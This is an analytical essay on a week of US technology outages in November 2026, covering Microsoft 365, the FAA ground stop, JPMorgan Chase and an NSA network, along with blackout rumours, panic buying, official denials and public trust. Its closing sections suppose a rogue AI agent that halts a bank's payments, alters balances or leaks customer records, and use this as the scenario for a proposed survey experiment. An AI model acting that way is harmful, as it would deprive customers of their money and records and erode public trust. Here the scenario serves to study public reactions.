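The Microsoft outage originated in July, when a software fix introduced a defect into the servers that route users' requests, but the defect caused no visible trouble for three months. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that Microsoft's tests missed it because they used different traffic patterns and less powerful machines. On 12 November, nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was offline for an unrelated reason, and Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, had just moved its traffic onto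 the servers that also handle email. When some servers failed at the busiest time of the American day, their work moved to the others, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) describes disruption at hundreds of British hospitals, GP practices and community health services. Some hospitals cancelled operations, and some staff went back to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put the worldwide cost at about $7 billion. But El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) says Microsoft's final report found no permanently lost business messages and ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes.

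The next day, a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a move from copper wire to fibre. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports what Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), later told Congress. The fibre line had a fault the technician didn't know about, so the router couldn't configure itself properly. The technician forced the installation through, and the network filled with messages. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stopped departures across the country. UA.News (2026) reports that all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

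The number of people affected is less clear. TMZ's *Massive Nationwide Ground Stop Cause Revealed After Flight Chaos* (2026) gives 1.5 million passengers, while FedScoop refers to hundreds of thousands of travellers. TMZ is mainly a celebrity news site, so its figure may be less reliable.

On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions. The bank blamed a software bug and said its customers still had access to their money, though some reported that their cash cards didn't work, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Customers of other banks noticed delays in payments to and from Chase customers, a small case of operational contagion that ended when Chase recovered that evening. An FBI official traced the fault to software the bank had released earlier that day, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan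 Chase Outage*.

Natti (2026), in *What's behind the barrage of tech outages?*, contradicts this, writing that the banks later admitted they had been the target of a cyberattack. The only detail she gives is that attackers obtained some JPMorgan marketing data from outside suppliers. Such a breach wouldn't explain slow payments, so she may have merged two separate events.

Finally, on 17 November, a classified network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for internal communications slowed down. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that this happened during "scheduled routine maintenance" and that its critical capabilities still worked. Some staff couldn't access their workplace systems. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, connected the failure to patches for a serious flaw, found with the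 help of AI, in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AND Magazine's Substack commentary *Washington Says It Wasn't An Attack* claims that the network was partly offline for at least three days, but the NSA has not confirmed this.

| What failed | How long | Who was affected | When a detailed cause came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 email and related services | 23 hours 50 minutes | Users in more than 70 countries | After 4 days |
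| US air traffic control | About 4.5 hours, then days of delays | Hundreds of thousands of passengers, perhaps 1.5 million | After 18 days |
| JPMorgan Chase payments | Several hours | An unknown share of 86 million customers, and people paying them | Same day, with little detail |
| NSA internal network | Unclear | Some of the agency's staff | Within about a day, with little detail |

### Generators, rumours and denials

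A rumour about a coming blackout was already spreading when the outages started. International Business Times UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* reports that the rumour began in late October and peaked on 17 November, the date of a planned test of the national emergency alert system. Posts warned of three to 90 days without power or internet. Fact-checkers found no planned shutdown and identified a manipulated video in which President Trump seemed to announce one.

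The investment firm Mizuho Securities said Costco's website had sold out of 21 of its 26 most expensive generators by 15 November, CBS News reported in *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages*. Mizuho attributed the sales to the outages and to "apocalyptic concerns" on social media.

However, the buying started before the outages. ConsumerAffairs' *Panic buying hits Costco as technology outages fuel fears of widespread disruptions* reports that Costco's finance chief noticed stronger sales of rice, water and batteries towards the end of October. Mizuho estimated that American sales grew by 11% to 12% in the last week of October, compared with 8.1% for the whole month. The rumour therefore better explains how the buying began, though the outages may have prolonged it by making the rumour look true. Judea Antoinette told the television station Fox 5 Atlanta that she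 had stocked up after being stuck overnight in Dallas, partly because she kept hearing that the news wasn't telling people the right thing (*FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*).

Senior officials repeatedly denied that there had been an attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of one and that the failures were completely unrelated. Senator Josh Hawley, usually an ally of the administration, replied that this would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026).

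Others blamed AI. Microsoft had to deny that AI was involved, and the suspicion spread so widely online that the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, published a rebuttal. The institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* mentions reports that bots had promoted the theory. Some of the posts may therefore not have come from real people, and counting them would be a poor way to measure what the public believed.

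### How unlikely was the coincidence?

Rob Karas, an official at CISA, said on 18 November that his team had compared the previous week's outages with those of the 52 weeks before. Outages were "up a little bit", but not significantly (MeriTalk (2026)). The comparison is useful, but his "last week" probably ended before the failures at Chase and the NSA, and a count of outages gives a small website the same weight as the national air traffic system.

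Hawley's remark can also be checked roughly. If America has 12 outages a year big enough for the national news, and they fall on random days, four of them would land within six days of each other only about once in 150 years. With 24 such outages a year, it would happen about once in seven years. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as big enough, and that threshold seems to have fallen during the week. On 16 November a fault at United Airlines delayed about 150 flights, which would normally be a minor story, but it was added to the list of outages because it followed a national ground stop.

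The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, and some might not be. *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust*, in The Straits Times, reports that Senator Mark Warner thought AI was finding so many software flaws that companies and agencies had to patch them all at once, on systems not built for that pace. Clayton gave a similar explanation. Their explanation fits the NSA and might fit the banks, since Cyprus Mail cites a report that Wall Street executives had told members of Congress much the same. It doesn't fit Microsoft, whose defect dated from July, or the FAA, which was replacing old cables.

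So Rubio's "completely unrelated" was too strong. Even without an attacker, a rush to patch could make several organisations fail in the same week, as a shared AI model could. It also means that AI could have contributed to the failures even though no AI system malfunctioned, which is hard to explain in a short denial.

### What people did

No public evidence shows that any critical function stopped because people refused to use it. Each service failed for technical reasons, and people went back to it when it worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Is everything just broken?* (2026) reported that air travel was smoother by Saturday morning and getting back to normal by Sunday afternoon. Tori Perkins, a traveller interviewed at San Diego airport, said she didn't necessarily believe what the government says, but she still hoped to board a plane that government controllers would guide.

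Her case shows why the three kinds of trust need separating. She doubted the officials who explain failures but still relied on the service. For the societal view to hold, people must lose trust in the service, or distrust of officials must at least be able to cause that loss. In November, widespread doubt about officials didn't noticeably reduce trust in the service.

The ground stop comes closest to a case of a service being lost because trust failed, but it was the FAA that lost trust in the system, not the public. Some radar and radio channels kept working throughout, but controllers were getting intermittent signals on both their main and backup lines. *FAA leader to face Congress*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, attributes the stop to these unreliable signals. Officials grounded the planes because they couldn't be sure what the system was showing them, and they were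 right to. The ESRB worries about a similar loss of trust between banks.

Chase is a better test of public behaviour than air travel, because its customers can switch to another bank. No newspaper reported a run on Chase. Individual American banks publish their deposit totals only quarterly, so the figures for the end of December will be the first to include the outage, and customers who moved money out for a week may have returned it by then. The outage also gave few customers much reason to move, because it lasted less than a day and their money was still there.

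On the afternoon of the outage, JPMorgan's shares were down 2.6%, Bank of America's 2.4% and Wells Fargo's 2.2%, according to The Straits Times' *JPMorgan works to fix ‘technical issue’ that triggers online banking delays*. If investors had lost faith in JPMorgan in particular, its shares would have fallen much more than the others, but the gap was at most 0.4 percentage points. Investors may have worried about all large banks, or bank shares may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the outage.

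In November, people were willing to wait for services that came back intact. Microsoft delivered the delayed emails, and no one has confirmed that any bank records were destroyed. We can infer little from this about how people would react if their balances came back altered, and the ESRB considers incorrect records the most dangerous case.

### Why the explanations didn't convince people

Alarm spread in November even though all the confirmed causes were accidents. The ESRB expects accidents to cause less alarm than attacks because they are explained sooner.

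Part of the reason is that the FAA reported no signs of malicious activity almost at once, but Bedford didn't describe a probable cause until 1 December. A good attacker might leave no signs in the first few hours, so people can't really rule out an attack until officials explain what caused the failure.

The FAA eventually gave an explanation, but two companies gave different ones. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the move to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, believes the device worked as the installer had configured it. Each company places most of the fault elsewhere. These accounts may all be partly true, but a passenger reading them in December could reasonably conclude that nobody was sure what had gone wrong.

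Officials had a reason to blame old equipment, because the administration wanted money for new equipment. After the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy nearly doubled his request for air traffic funding to $50 billion, and Trump said the "silver lining" was that Congress now seemed receptive. This motive doesn't make their explanation false. Bedford later put much of the blame on how the contractor had installed the new router.

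This evidence weakens the ESRB's expectation somewhat but doesn't refute it. Refuting it would require a comparable attack that caused no more alarm than these outages did, and a confirmed attack on air traffic control would probably have frightened people much more. The ESRB's reasoning also fits the evidence fairly well, since alarm lasted while explanations were missing. But Chase gave a cause the same day, and people still counted its failure as part of the pattern. Explaining one outage quickly may not reassure people much when they want an explanation for all four.

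### What surveys can add

Measuring a fall in trust requires knowing what people thought beforehand, and Americans were already sceptical before November. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 59% trusted Washington to do what is right only some of the time, and 17% never did. In a national poll from October 2026, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Many of the people who disbelieved officials or suspected AI in November probably felt much the same in October. No published poll seems to have repeated these questions since the outages.

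After the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, over 78% of 2,000 British adults surveyed said they now worried about how heavily organisations rely on IT systems and software providers (BetaNews' *UK public worried about over reliance on IT following CrowdStrike problems* (2024)). Most of them presumably kept using the same banks and airlines. The survey is weak evidence of a loss of trust, because the organiser of a cyber security trade show paid for it and there was no earlier figure to compare.

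Ukraine is a harsher case, because its power cuts are frequent and a known enemy causes them. In late 2025 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked 547 people what caused the outages. About 57% named Russian strikes, but 29% blamed their own authorities for not preparing well enough (UNN's *Most Ukrainians named Russian strikes as the cause of power outages*). With that sample size, each figure could be off by about four points. So even a government that can prove it was attacked doesn't escape blame. A government facing a rogue agent would have less of an excuse, because somebody chose to install the agent.

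Survey experiments can separate the effect of an incident from the distrust people already had. Researchers randomly assign people to see different news reports, then compare their answers. Because the groups are alike on average beforehand, a difference in their answers comes from the reports. Political scientists including Ryan Shandler, Miguel Gomez and Daphna Canetti have used this method to study reactions to cyberattacks.

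To test the societal view, researchers could have one group read that an AI agent had halted a bank's payments for a day, another that it had altered balances, a third that it had leaked customers' records, and a fourth something unrelated. Each group could then answer separate questions about its trust in the bank, banks in general and the government. If about half of people trust banks to begin with, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point fall. They should ask everyone again a month later, since a fall that has disappeared by then would do little lasting harm. The answers may still differ from reactions to a real failure, because respondents would not rely on the imaginary bank to pay their rent.

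### Fragile, resilient or dependent on candour

The suspicion that followed the outages was mostly fear of what might come next, and it led people to prepare rather than abandon the services that had failed. People who think trust is fragile can still point to how fast the suspicion spread, and to a baseless rumour that led people to buy generators. *America's outages expose a crisis of trust*, an opinion column by Al-Aqidi, notes that some Americans went within days from being unable to open an email to wondering whether there would be water in the tap.

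The argument that trust is resilient is based on how quickly people came back. For outages like these, it is the stronger of the two arguments. But it supports only limited conclusions, because the outages were short, nothing important was permanently lost, and people often had no alternative.

Al-Aqidi puts more weight on how authorities communicate. She observes that people can act at once on a warning to stock up, while a grounded passenger who hears that an investigation is under way still has to decide whether to go home. The response to the Microsoft outage in November provides some support for this. When the outage disrupted email and online crime reporting at some British police forces, the National Police Chiefs' Council told people with urgent concerns to telephone, and to call 999 in an emergency. This advice was useful whether or not people believed Microsoft's account of the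 cause.

Other statements worked less well. JPMorgan's assurance that customers still had access to their funds can't have persuaded anyone whose card had just been refused at a cash machine. The NSA described its problem as routine maintenance, and Clayton then connected it to a serious flaw that AI had found. The two statements are compatible, but the second makes the first look evasive. Al-Aqidi adds that the White House fired its National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, shortly after he and others had denied an attack. People could easily suspect a connection, though there may have been none.

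This evidence does not prove that more candid official statements would have calmed people, and some would have believed the rumour regardless. But candour costs less than most of the other defences, and it would matter more in an incident involving an AI agent, because the public is already inclined to blame AI and the operator may not know the cause for weeks.

A bank whose systems have failed could say straight away which services have stopped, which records it has checked, how customers can pay an urgent bill and when it will give its next update. It should be much slower to say there was no attack, because it might have to take that back a few days later.
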